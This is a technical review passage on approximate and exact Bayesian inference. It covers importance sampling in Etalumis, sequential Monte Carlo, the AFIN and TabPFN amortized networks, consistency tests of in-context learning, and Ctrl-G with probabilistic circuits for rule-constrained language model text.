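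A calculation based on the variance of the weights would give an even higher figure, about e^100 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that such calculations often greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that the typical error can be moderate even when the variance is infinite.

Etalumis used 2 million samples, which is about e^14.5. If the theorem's condition holds, the weighted answer can be accurate only if the total mismatch was below about 14.5 nats. For a trace with 5,000 random choices, that allows an average of less than 0.003 nats per choice. If the mismatch was that small, it was probably because most of Sherpa's random choices barely affect the detector reading, rather than because the network was that accurate everywhere. The posterior for such a choice is almost the same as its prior, and a draw from the prior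 multiplies the weight by exactly 1. The difficulty therefore depends on how many choices the data are informative about. Baydin and colleagues planned to use more complex decays and a more detailed detector, which would probably increase that number.

Rare events require more samples. The number needed to estimate a small probability to within a given percentage depends on the divergence between the proposal and the part of the posterior in which the event happens. Even a proposal that matches the posterior exactly needs about a million samples for an event with posterior probability 10^−6. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this result with a necessary and sufficient condition.

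Users can seldom calculate D, because it depends on the posterior they are trying to find. They also can't safely rely on the usual check, which estimates the variance from the samples themselves. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the samples will very probably pass this check by a certain sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs. This check fails in one of their examples, where the proposal almost never produces a point that has half the probability. The same problem of missed modes also affects DINGO.

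### Resampling and MCMC moves

Sequential Monte Carlo needs less computation because it corrects errors before they accumulate. It advances a population of runs together, pausing after each block of choices to copy runs with high weights and discard runs with low ones. If the 500 independent variables are divided into 50 blocks of ten, each block has a mismatch of only 1 nat, for which a population of 1,000 is enough. The whole computation takes 50,000 block-length simulations, compared with 5 × 10^21 full runs.

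Repeated copying reduces variety, so after 50 rounds the surviving runs may all descend from a handful of ancestors and share the same early choices. MCMC moves can restore some variety by randomly changing choices within each copy, using steps that leave the current target distribution unchanged. These moves work badly where MCMC does, such as when the posterior has widely separated modes.

Resampling also needs evidence that arrives while the program is running. Staton's slides, *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, give a good example from Lew and colleagues, in which a language model must continue "The Fed says" using only short words. The program can check each word as it appears and drop runs that can no longer succeed.

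The detector reading enters the calculation only when a Sherpa run is complete. Before that, the only available weight is the ratio of prior to proposal probabilities. Resampling on this ratio would favour decays that are common in general and undo the network's guidance. To resample usefully, the system would need to estimate how well an unfinished run will explain the reading, which would probably require another network.

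### What a correctness proof covers

An inference program can be provably correct in the limit of infinitely many samples and still be useless after any practical number of them. In *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues (2019) found that rejection loops can cause this problem in inference compilation.

Suppose a loop tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the network proposes heads with probability 0.8. Each tails multiplies the run's weight by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A loop with one more tails is a fifth as likely to be proposed, but its squared weight is 6.25 times as large, so it contributes 1.25 times as much to the average squared weight. These contributions grow without limit as loops get longer, so the variance is infinite. The average weight is still correct, so the method is correct in the limit, but in practice an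 occasional long loop can dominate all the other runs.

Naderiparizi and colleagues say that this can produce wrong results "without warning". To fix this, they keep only the accepted draw's weight and multiply it by an estimate of the ratio of the network's acceptance rate to the prior's. They proved that the old and new weights have the same average, and that the loop no longer causes infinite variance. In a test with a known answer, the new method converged faster and had a much larger effective sample size.

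They also reported that pyprob, the software behind Etalumis, contained a version that left out the correction factor. This is a different kind of fault, because the answer can stay wrong however long the program runs. The omission matters only when different runs pass through different loops, since otherwise the missing factor is the same for every run and cancels. The 2018 tau study avoided both problems by drawing all the numbers inside these loops from the prior.

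A formal proof of correctness would have exposed the missing factor but not the infinite variance. Much of the research on verified inference addresses faults like the missing factor. *Caesar* (2026) presents a deductive verifier, a tool for proving that a probabilistic program meets a written specification. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (2025) and *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) cover proofs about sampling code. Such a proof can establish that a routine for drawing Gaussian numbers produces a Gaussian, but there is no comparable routine for drawing from Sherpa's posterior.

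Gen and its related languages reduce the risk of coding errors in another way. Users write a model and their own proposals for it, and the system automatically calculates the weights and acceptance probabilities. SMCP3, the 2023 method that Russell co-authored, extends this to sequential Monte Carlo. Automating these calculations makes it safer to write special-purpose proposals, which Russell considered necessary for most applications, but it doesn't establish whether a particular proposal is good enough to work with a thousand samples.

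To be sure that a particular answer is accurate, we need a bound on its error after a finite computation. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) developed a way to compute guaranteed bounds on posteriors for general probabilistic programs. Because of the hardness theorems, no such method can be both fast and tight for every program, and the most expressive languages even allow models whose posterior is uncomputable. Sherpa's posterior would be very hard to bound. A method that simply split the range of each random choice in two would have to consider 2^5,000 regions for a trace with 5,000 choices.

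### One network for many models

The Etalumis network works only for Sherpa with one particular detector, and a change to the model may require new training. A general-purpose system that builds or revises its own models could not spend thousands of node-hours on training each time. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a single network, AFIN, that takes a description of the model as part of its input.

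AFIN's design generalises an exact calculation. Suppose an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and two measurements, each with error variance 1, give 2 and 4. The prior and the two measurements each have a precision of 1, so the total precision is 3. Their precision-weighted values are 0, 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The posterior has mean 6/3 = 2 and variance 1/3. No such simple sum exists for other kinds of prior and measurement. AFIN learns to turn each one into a list of numbers, lets these lists influence one another, adds them up and converts the total into a Gaussian posterior.

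The network has 4.55 million parameters and trained in under 24 hours on one GPU. It covers three types of prior and four types of likelihood, and its training models had up to 16 latent variables and 256 observations. A pass takes about 15 milliseconds. On simulated models of the kinds it was trained on, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 87.5 per cent of the time.

Importance weights again improve the answers. On 12 real data sets, AFIN with up to 500 million weighted samples came closer to the results of a long MCMC run than any competing method, and took about 2 to 10 seconds per data set. The time comparison somewhat favours AFIN, which ran on a GPU while its competitors ran on a single processor core. Ko and Domke chose the single core because the competitors ran better on it in preliminary tests. On simulated problems with little data or mixed observation types, MCMC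 was more accurate when it had enough time.

The answers can become unreliable outside the training range. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 91 per cent of the time in tests with up to 400 observations, but only 57 per cent of the time in tests with up to 1,024. On problems with more latent variables than in training, weighting reduced the error in the means but increased it in the covariances. MCMC was the most accurate method on these problems and took about 300 seconds for each. Adding a new type of likelihood took about five hours of GPU time, much less than training a new network.

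AFIN handles only models with one set of continuous latent variables and observations that are independent once those variables are known. This excludes Sherpa's branching traces, NET-VISA's unknown number of events and QMR-DT's binary disease variables. Its Gaussian output also cannot represent a posterior with separate modes. Ko and Domke compare AFIN with a more general network by Mike Wu and Noah Goodman (2022), which accepts the text of any probabilistic program. That network approached MCMC's accuracy only after additional fitting to each task.

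## TabPFN: predictions from a prior without an explicit posterior

AFIN returns a posterior over latent variables, but many users only want a prediction. A bank deciding on a loan may only need to know how likely the applicant is to repay, not which explanation of its past loans is correct. Prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, output such predictions without computing a posterior. The best-known one, TabPFN, fills in a missing column of a table.

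### Learning to predict from simulated data sets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced PFNs in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. A PFN approximates the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible label for a new row, given the rows already seen. In principle one calculates it by averaging over all possible explanations of the data:

P(label | new row, table) = sum over explanations of P(label | new row, explanation) × P(explanation | table)

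Suppose a bag holds two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Someone draws a coin at random and gets heads, heads, tails in three tosses. This sequence has probability 0.128 with the first type and 0.032 with the second, so the posterior probability of the first type is 0.8. The next toss is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

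A PFN learns to give this answer from simulations:

1. Draw an explanation from the prior (here, a type of coin).
2. Use it to generate a data set.
3. Hide some of the labels.
4. Adjust the network to increase the log probability that it gives to the hidden labels, given the rest of the data set.

Sixty-eight per cent of the simulated sequences that begin heads, heads, tails continue with heads. As with neural posterior estimation, the correct probability has the best average log score, so training pushes the network towards 0.68. The same applies to every data set the prior can produce, because a label's predictive probability is the share of simulations with that data set in which the label comes next. The network with the best possible score therefore makes exact Bayesian predictions, even though its training data never include the type of coin.

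The method requires only a program that samples from the prior. Müller and colleagues tested it on Gaussian processes with known settings, where they could compute the exact answer, and the PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the settings were unknown, the PFN had a better average log score than a standard MCMC method and was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster, not counting training.

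### A prior over causal models

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the second version of TabPFN. Its prior is a program that generates random causal models. For each artificial table, the program samples a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It assigns each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. The program feeds random numbers into the graph once for each row, then picks some nodes as the visible columns and another as the label. Finally, it may distort values, round them or delete some.

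Hollmann and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on about 130 million of these tables. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors. Given a real table in which only some rows have labels, the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights.

They tested it on 29 classification and 28 regression data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The competitors included CatBoost and XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees and had long been the standard choice for tables. Each method trained on 90 per cent of the rows and predicted the rest, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Scores run from 0 for the worst method on a data set to 1 for the best:

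| Task | Settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification | tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression | tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on a classification data set and beat competitors that had four hours for tuning. The scaled scores can make small differences look large. If all methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on some data set, a gap of 0.187 on this scale would be less than 0.004 in the original units. TabPFN is slow at predicting one row at a time, taking 0.2 seconds with 10,000 training rows, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

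### Later versions and outside comparisons

The company Prior Labs now develops TabPFN. Its report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a version that accepts a million rows and ranks first on all seven benchmarks in the report. On one, TabArena, it beat the best rival pretrained network in 57 per cent of comparisons and the best method without pretraining in 96 per cent. On another, BeyondArena, carefully tuned conventional neural networks were still better on large tables and on tables whose test rows came from later dates or new groups, such as a different hospital. Some of TabPFN's developers also helped to create these two benchmarks.

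Comparisons on medical data are less favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores for the previous version, TabPFN-3, on eight clinical data sets. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four, mostly by small margins, but clearly lower on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). Another comparison states its conclusion in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

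None of these benchmarks measures how accurately TabPFN performs Bayesian inference. A network's score on real tables depends both on how close it comes to the exact predictions and on how well the prior describes real tables. If the prior is poor, an inaccurate network could score higher than exact inference.

### What the predictions leave out

Suppose a hospital's records show that patients with a high level of a protein often have a particular disease. The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may raise the protein. Both causal models can produce the same records, so they give the same prediction for a new patient. But a drug that lowers the protein would prevent the disease only if the protein is the cause. TabPFN's prior includes causal models of both kinds, but the network outputs only the probability that the patient has the disease, not the probability that the protein causes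 it.

Researchers have trained other PFNs to predict the effects of interventions. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the training tables imply a prior for any such effect, whether or not anyone chose it, and that this prior can bias the estimates.

Users also can't correct TabPFN's answers with importance weights, as they can DINGO's, because TabPFN proposes no explanation to weight. They could try to weight a proposed label instead, but that requires the joint probability of the label and the table, which is a sum over every causal model in the prior and so is the same intractable evidence term. Hollmann and colleagues use TabPFN to estimate the density of a row by predicting its columns one after another, but that density is a product of the network's predictions, so it provides no independent check on them.

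People can still read TabPFN's prior, since it is a program, but it describes random graphs and functions in general and contains no medical facts. A doctor can dispute QMR-DT's prior probability for each disease, whereas TabPFN's prior has settings such as the typical number of nodes in a graph.

The finished product also departs from the Bayesian predictor for that prior. Hollmann and colleagues chose the prior's settings partly by how well the trained networks predicted real development data. By default, TabPFN averages predictions from several transformed copies of each table. It also makes classification probabilities slightly more extreme to improve calibration, which would turn a correct 0.68 into 0.70. A variant in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) performs better after further training on real tables, so no readable program fully describes its prior. The 2026 report describes the changes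 to the prior in one paragraph and does not disclose how its two most capable commercial variants work.

### Comparisons with exact answers

When a problem is small enough, researchers can check a network against the exact Bayesian answer. *Universal priors* (2026) did this with priors over only 2, 5 or 10 distributions, and found the network "remarkably close" to the exact estimator. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers could approximate Bayesian predictions in a range of settings, but the approximation got worse as the number of data dimensions and prior components increased.

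*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers matched exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits, while simpler networks of the same size did far worse. In one task, the network had to work out a hidden one-to-one mapping. With ten items, there are about 3.6 million possible mappings, too many to memorize.

A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), summarizes the same experiments with much looser figures. It gives a divergence below 0.05 bits for a task that involved tracking a hidden state. Predicting heads with probability 0.63 for a fair coin is an error of about 0.05 bits. It also gives an average difference below 0.1 bits between the entropy of the network's predictions and that of the exact ones for the mapping task. Entropy measures only how uncertain a prediction is, so this comparison would miss some serious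 errors, such as predicting 0.7 when the exact probability is 0.3, because both have the same entropy.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) is the most relevant test of PFNs and uses a more realistic prior. It separates the network's approximation error from errors due to the prior and the context, and measures the approximation error against a reference predictive distribution. The networks generally came very close to the reference. Some error remained, especially for data that were rare under the prior, and larger networks did not remove it.

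In these cases, separately trained networks also disagreed, so users can partly check a prediction by comparing networks, without knowing the exact answer. If two networks trained on the same prior predict 0.3 and 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.1 or more. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because the networks may share an error. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging several networks consistently improved predictions.

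### Tables larger than those in training

The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows, but its predictions kept improving as tables grew beyond that size. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argues that Bayesian inference does not explain this, because training gives no reason to expect Bayesian predictions at table sizes the network was not trained on. He instead treats a PFN such as TabPFN as an ordinary statistical method with many settings tuned in advance on simulated tasks.

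The error of such a method consists of variance, which is how much a prediction changes with the particular rows in the table, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many possible tables. Nagler proved that the variance of a simplified transformer disappears as the table grows, whatever its weights, because each row has less and less influence. Bias can disappear only if rows that differ greatly from the one being predicted eventually lose all influence. In a transformer they always keep some, so we should not expect its bias to disappear.

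Nagler then ran the first TabPFN on 500 simulated data sets with five input columns. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, as predicted. The bias fell until there were about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the rows most similar to the one being predicted, the bias continued to fall. Under fairly general conditions, exact Bayesian predictions would converge to the best approximation that the prior allows.

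This limitation may also apply to the 2025 results. Hollmann and colleagues trained their version on tables of up to 2,048 rows and tested it on tables of up to 10,000. The proof about the ideal predictor does not directly establish what the network computes for tables with more than 2,048 rows, however accurate its predictions are.

### Consistency tests

Large language models can also predict from examples in their input without changing their weights, and many researchers have suggested that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Nobody designed a prior for these models, so there is no single correct posterior to compare them with. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tests whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another.

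They used the martingale property, which the coin example illustrates. After heads, heads, tails, the probability of heads is 0.68. Suppose the predictor generates the fourth toss and uses it to predict the fifth. If the generated toss is heads, the probability of heads rises to about 0.765, and if it is tails, it falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before. Generated data contain no new information, so on average they should not change a prediction. Every Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the data does not matter.

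Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to show why this property matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to simulate the other 50 to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the property fails, the forecast may depend on the order in which the model simulates the remaining patients, even though that order has no medical meaning.

The experiments tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, though only some included GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 often did not. Violations became common when the models generated 100 more. With Gaussian data, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. For some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with additional data than it would under Bayesian inference.

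These results are good evidence that the models were not exact Bayesian predictors, but long sequences are a demanding test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step makes at least one error in 100 steps about 63 per cent of the time. The data were also simple and artificial, and much more capable language models have appeared since.

A predictor can pass the test without using the intended prior. For example, one that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes perfectly, because it is the correct Bayesian predictor for someone certain that the coin is fair.

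TabPFN has failed similar tests. According to *TabMGP* (2025), Nagler and David Rügamer found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property and used it only for the first step of their method. *TabMGP* still uses TabPFN at every step to generate new data. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) examined consistency across columns. For example, a network can predict a person's income directly, or predict their education first and average the income predictions over the possible levels of education. Both routes should give the same answer, but in the networks tested they did not. Even a good approximation will rarely be perfectly consistent, so the size of the discrepancy matters.

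### Looking inside the networks

Researchers have also looked inside TabPFN for the steps of its calculation. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) gave the model tables in which the label was a × b + c and could read the intermediate product a × b from the middle layers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) switched off or replaced the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between cells of the table. On both of the paper's artificial data sets, one head mattered much more than the others.

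*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) found that PFNs represent the frequencies in their data, or how rapidly the values rise and fall. This representation can be read as a kernel, the function that specifies a Gaussian process. This comes closer to identifying a statistical model inside the network, but the kernel is not a probability distribution over causal models.

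The follow-up paper reports that in Agarwal's much smaller networks, the strength of attention to each possibility roughly matches its exact posterior probability. If TabPFN contained something similar, researchers would struggle to recognize it, because nobody can compute the exact posterior over its causal models for comparison.

### Two readings of TabPFN

One can regard a PFN as a fast approximation to a specified ideal. *Position* (2025), whose full title describes prior-fitted networks as the future of Bayesian prediction, takes this view. The developers choose the prior, a theorem defines the correct answer, and calibration tests on simulated tables take little compute.

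McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, is more sceptical and treats TabPFN as a black box with an unusual training set. Once TabPFN has received a training table, it is a function from inputs to predictions, mathematically no different from any other fitted model.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the Bayesian one is most useful when the prior is available and the data resemble the training simulations. It offers much less assurance about a commercial variant with undisclosed methods, or a table far larger than any in training. In those cases, a bank can test the predictor on its own past loans, as it would any other black box. A hospital choosing between treatments would also need to know which causal explanation the data support, and the predictions alone do not show that.

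## Ctrl-G and probabilistic circuits: restricting the model so that exact inference is cheap

Most of the systems described so far start with a model that suits the problem and then approximate its answers. Designers can instead allow only models whose exact answers take little computation. Probabilistic circuits are a well-developed family of such models. Ctrl-G, a 2024 system, uses a simple circuit to make a language model's output satisfy given rules.

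### Sums, products and two conditions

Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, contrasts circuits with neural networks, which are easy to run but learn only one or a few reasoning tasks each. For example, a network trained to predict a disease from symptoms cannot be used to predict one symptom from the others. A circuit represents the joint distribution of all the variables and can compute either prediction in one or a few passes.

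A circuit's leaves give the probabilities of single variables. Product nodes multiply the values of the nodes that feed into them, which are called their children, and sum nodes take a weighted average. Suppose 30 per cent of a café's customers order tea (A) with probability 0.9 and cake (B) with probability 0.2. The other 70 per cent order tea with probability 0.1 and cake with probability 0.6. Within each group the two orders are independent. The circuit has a product node for each group and a sum node on top:

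P(A and B) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.096

To find P(A), one has to sum over both values of B. The circuit does this by setting its B leaves to 1 and repeating the same calculation:

P(A) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.34

The probability that a tea drinker orders cake, P(B | A), is therefore 0.096 / 0.34, or about 0.28. In a circuit with 1,000 yes-or-no variables, setting 990 leaves to 1 replaces a sum of 2^990 terms. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit.

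The shortcut is valid if the circuit meets two conditions. One is decomposability, which means that the children of a product node share no variables. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves that both describe A, and A has probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The product is 0.09 whether A is true or false, so the correct total is 0.18. Setting both leaves to 1 gives 1 instead, because it also counts terms in which A is true in one leaf and false in the other. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) explains that decomposability rules out such conflicting values.

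Smoothness means that all the children of a sum node cover the same variables. If the second group had no leaf for cake, a sum over the two values of B should count that group twice, but the single pass would count it once. Engineers can make any circuit smooth with a modest increase in size, so decomposability is the main restriction on the model.

Finding the most probable combination of values, as NET-VISA tries to do, requires a further condition called determinism. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) defines a circuit as deterministic if at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any given input. The café circuit is not deterministic, because a customer who orders tea and cake could belong to either group.

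### How Ctrl-G chooses the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose its text must contain the phrase "gets cold". To choose each token correctly, the system must compute the probability that the rest of the text will contain the phrase, which requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token continuations.

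In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) replace this sum with one that a circuit can compute. They sample text from the language model and fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to it. An HMM moves through a sequence of hidden states, one per token. Each state has one table of probabilities for the token it produces and another for the next state. An HMM is a smooth and decomposable circuit.

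Ctrl-G converts the user's rule into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the text token by token and is in one of a fixed number of states at each step. To track the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: the phrase has not begun, the last word was "gets", or the phrase is complete.

In the HMM, the chance of meeting the rule depends only on the current hidden state, the automaton's state and the number of tokens left. Ctrl-G calculates these chances backwards, from the last token to the first. After the last token, the chance is 1 if the phrase is complete and 0 otherwise. At each earlier position, it is the average of the following position's values over the possible next tokens and hidden states. With 32,768 hidden states and three automaton states, Ctrl-G computes about 98,000 numbers per position instead of listing the possible continuations.

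Ctrl-G then multiplies the language model's probability for each next token by the HMM's estimate of the probability that the rule will be met after that token. Suppose the language model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "gets" 0.1, and the HMM estimates the probability of completing the phrase as 0.02 after "is" and 0.3 after "gets". The products are 0.018 and 0.030, so after normalization Ctrl-G picks "gets" with probability 0.63.

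### Constraint satisfaction and text quality

On a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G with GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, used all the concepts every time. An earlier method using a trained classifier reached 47 per cent. Ctrl-G also scored higher than its predecessor, GeLaTo, on similarity to human sentences.

The main test was story editing. Zhang and colleagues paired TULU2, a language model with seven billion parameters, with an HMM of about two billion parameters fitted to five million samples. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in it, sometimes with required phrases, a required length or both. There were 800 test cases. Human raters scored the quality of the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The "acceptable" columns give the share of constrained cases in which the text met the rules and scored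 above 3:

| System | Continuing: quality | Rules met | Acceptable | Filling a gap: quality | Rules met | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 alone | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often broke the rules. Current language models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2024 and may well follow such rules more often, but prompting still doesn't guarantee that they will follow them every time.

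### The guarantee and its limits

Ctrl-G's text always satisfies the automaton's constraint, because a token gets zero weight if the HMM assigns zero probability to satisfying the constraint after it. This holds even if the HMM approximates the language model poorly, provided that it assigns the constraint a nonzero probability at the start.

A program can offer this guarantee without computing exact probabilities, by blocking every token after which the rule can't be met. Zhang and colleagues asked one such program for a sentence ending in "in the park", and it attached the phrase to unrelated text. Ctrl-G wrote a natural sentence about a man and a woman walking there. Exact inference makes the text more fluent because it steers the sentence towards the phrase well before the end.

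The HMM's probabilities may differ from the language model's. If the language model's chance of completing the phrase after "gets" were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correct probability of choosing "gets" would be 0.36 instead of 0.63. Sampling with either probability would always produce text that includes the phrase, but the mixture of texts would differ. One could estimate the correct chance by sampling many continuations from the language model and counting how many contain the phrase, but this is slow when the chance is small.

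The mismatch can be large. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, gave an HMM the beginning of a sentence about firing someone "after just one". Its predictions for the next word were almost identical whether the person fired was a coach or an employee, although "season" is much more likely for a coach. They therefore used the language model's representation of the text so far to set the probabilities of the HMM's current hidden state, while the HMM still calculated the probabilities of future text exactly. This reduced perplexity by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. (A perplexity of 40 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.) The generated text still followed the rules every time, although part of the calculation now comes from a neural network.

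*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during language model training. The HMM approximates the model as it was at the start of training, so the approximation may get worse as the model changes.

The rules also have to be simple. A rule about the tenth word from the end of a text of unknown length requires an automaton with 1,024 states, because it has to track which of the last ten words qualified. A rule about the thirtieth word from the end requires about a billion. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), Sun and Meel handle such rules by estimating the HMM's probabilities through sampling. They prove a bound on the error under mild assumptions, but it is relative to the HMM, not the language model. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the exact method to nested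 structures, such as matching brackets.

### Distributions that no small circuit can represent

Inference on any circuit is fast relative to the circuit's size, so a hard inference problem requires a circuit that is too large to build. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) rejects the general claim that circuits cannot scale, but acknowledges that in the worst case a circuit is exponentially larger than the logical formula it was translated from.

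James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi proved in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) that circuits that compute one explicit function, or approximate it ever more closely, must grow exponentially. The minimum circuit size is 2^(m/30240), where m grows with the square root of the number of variables. This bound barely constrains circuits of practical size, since even for m = 302,400 it only requires a size above 1,024. Martens and Medabalimi thought a tighter analysis could probably make the constant 30,240 much smaller.

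Leland and Choi (2025) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that it is NP-hard even to approximate an arbitrary distribution to within a total variation distance of 1/4 using any model that can efficiently compute marginals (the probabilities of some variables with the rest summed out).

The proof adds a yes-or-no variable Y to a logical formula and defines a distribution that gives equal probability to each solution of the formula with Y true and to one extra combination with Y false. If the formula has no solution, Y is never true. If it has at least one, Y is true with probability at least 1/2. For the three-clause formula in the section on hardness, which has two solutions, the probability is 2/3. An approximation of this probability with error below 1/4 would show whether the formula has a solution, because it would be below 1/4 if there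 is none and above 1/4 otherwise.

Leland and Choi also show that a circuit within a small total distance of the correct distribution can still give rare events very inaccurate probabilities. If the distance is 0.01, the circuit could give an event of probability 0.001 a probability of 0.011, or zero. Anything the system infers after observing that event could then be badly wrong. If circuits must also be deterministic, some distributions with small decomposable circuits need exponentially large ones, even for a rough approximation.

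### Has the gap to neural models narrowed?

The computation an HMM needs grows with the square of the number of hidden states. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the HMM's large transition table with two sparse ones, which let them go from about 33,000 hidden states to 524,000. At that size, the sparse version needs about 360 times less arithmetic per token than the full table.

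They compared it with two diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. The first column measures prediction of single characters and the second prediction of tokens. Lower is better in both:

| Model | Bits per character (text8) | Perplexity (One Billion Word) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 1.69 | 321 |
| Sparse "Monarch" HMM | 1.57 | 190 |
| D3PM, diffusion model, 2021 | at most 1.61 | at most 138 |
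| SEDD, diffusion model, 2024 | at most 1.47 | at most 40 |

On characters, the circuit came close to the neural models in this comparison. But *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a different version of SEDD at 1.39 bits per character or better, and a model that uses external data at 1.24 or better. The circuit is at least 0.18 bits per character worse than this version of SEDD. Over 256 characters that adds up to 46 bits, so SEDD typically gives the passage at least 70 trillion times the probability that the circuit does. On small images, the 2025 circuit needed 4.62 bits per dimension, while RealNVP, a neural model from 2017, needed 4.28. The new circuits have closed part of the gap on characters but remain far behind on tokens and images.

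Larger circuits may not be enough to catch up. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) measured how much of the dependence between parts of an image a circuit learns. Each doubling of the number of hidden states lets a circuit capture up to one more bit of dependence, but the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, they could have captured 11 bits but learned 3.62, while the data contained at least 8.37. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 20 more doublings, or a million times as many states. Better training could change this, and Shao and Liu got better results by using early measurements to choose among starting points.

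*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes in the design. An HMM predicts the next word by averaging fixed distributions, one for each hidden state. If no state gives "season" a probability above 0.4, no context can raise it above 0.4. When Zhao and colleagues replaced this average with the output step of an ordinary language model, the HMM performed about as well as a small transformer on one standard set of texts, though not on a larger one. But the changed model no longer consists only of sums and products, so the one-pass calculation of marginals no longer applies.

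The other cause is that most large circuits fix in advance how to group the variables, whereas a transformer's connections between words vary with the text. On artificial data whose dependencies matched the circuit's grouping, the circuit's average loss was about 3.15, compared with 3.02 for a transformer. When the grouping did not match, the circuit's loss was about 6.3. A circuit that combined two groupings did better than one with a single grouping on mixed artificial data, but not on real news text. Zhao and colleagues caution that most of their evidence about grouping comes from artificial data.

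### A weak model with exact answers, or a strong one with unknown error?

Exact inference helps with assurance by removing one possible source of failure. If a circuit gives a bad answer, engineers know the fault lies in the model rather than in a sampler that missed a mode. A circuit's answers are also consistent with one another. In the café model, the probability of cake is 0.48 whether one calculates it directly or averages over tea drinkers and everyone else. The networks trained on tables in the previous section failed such tests.

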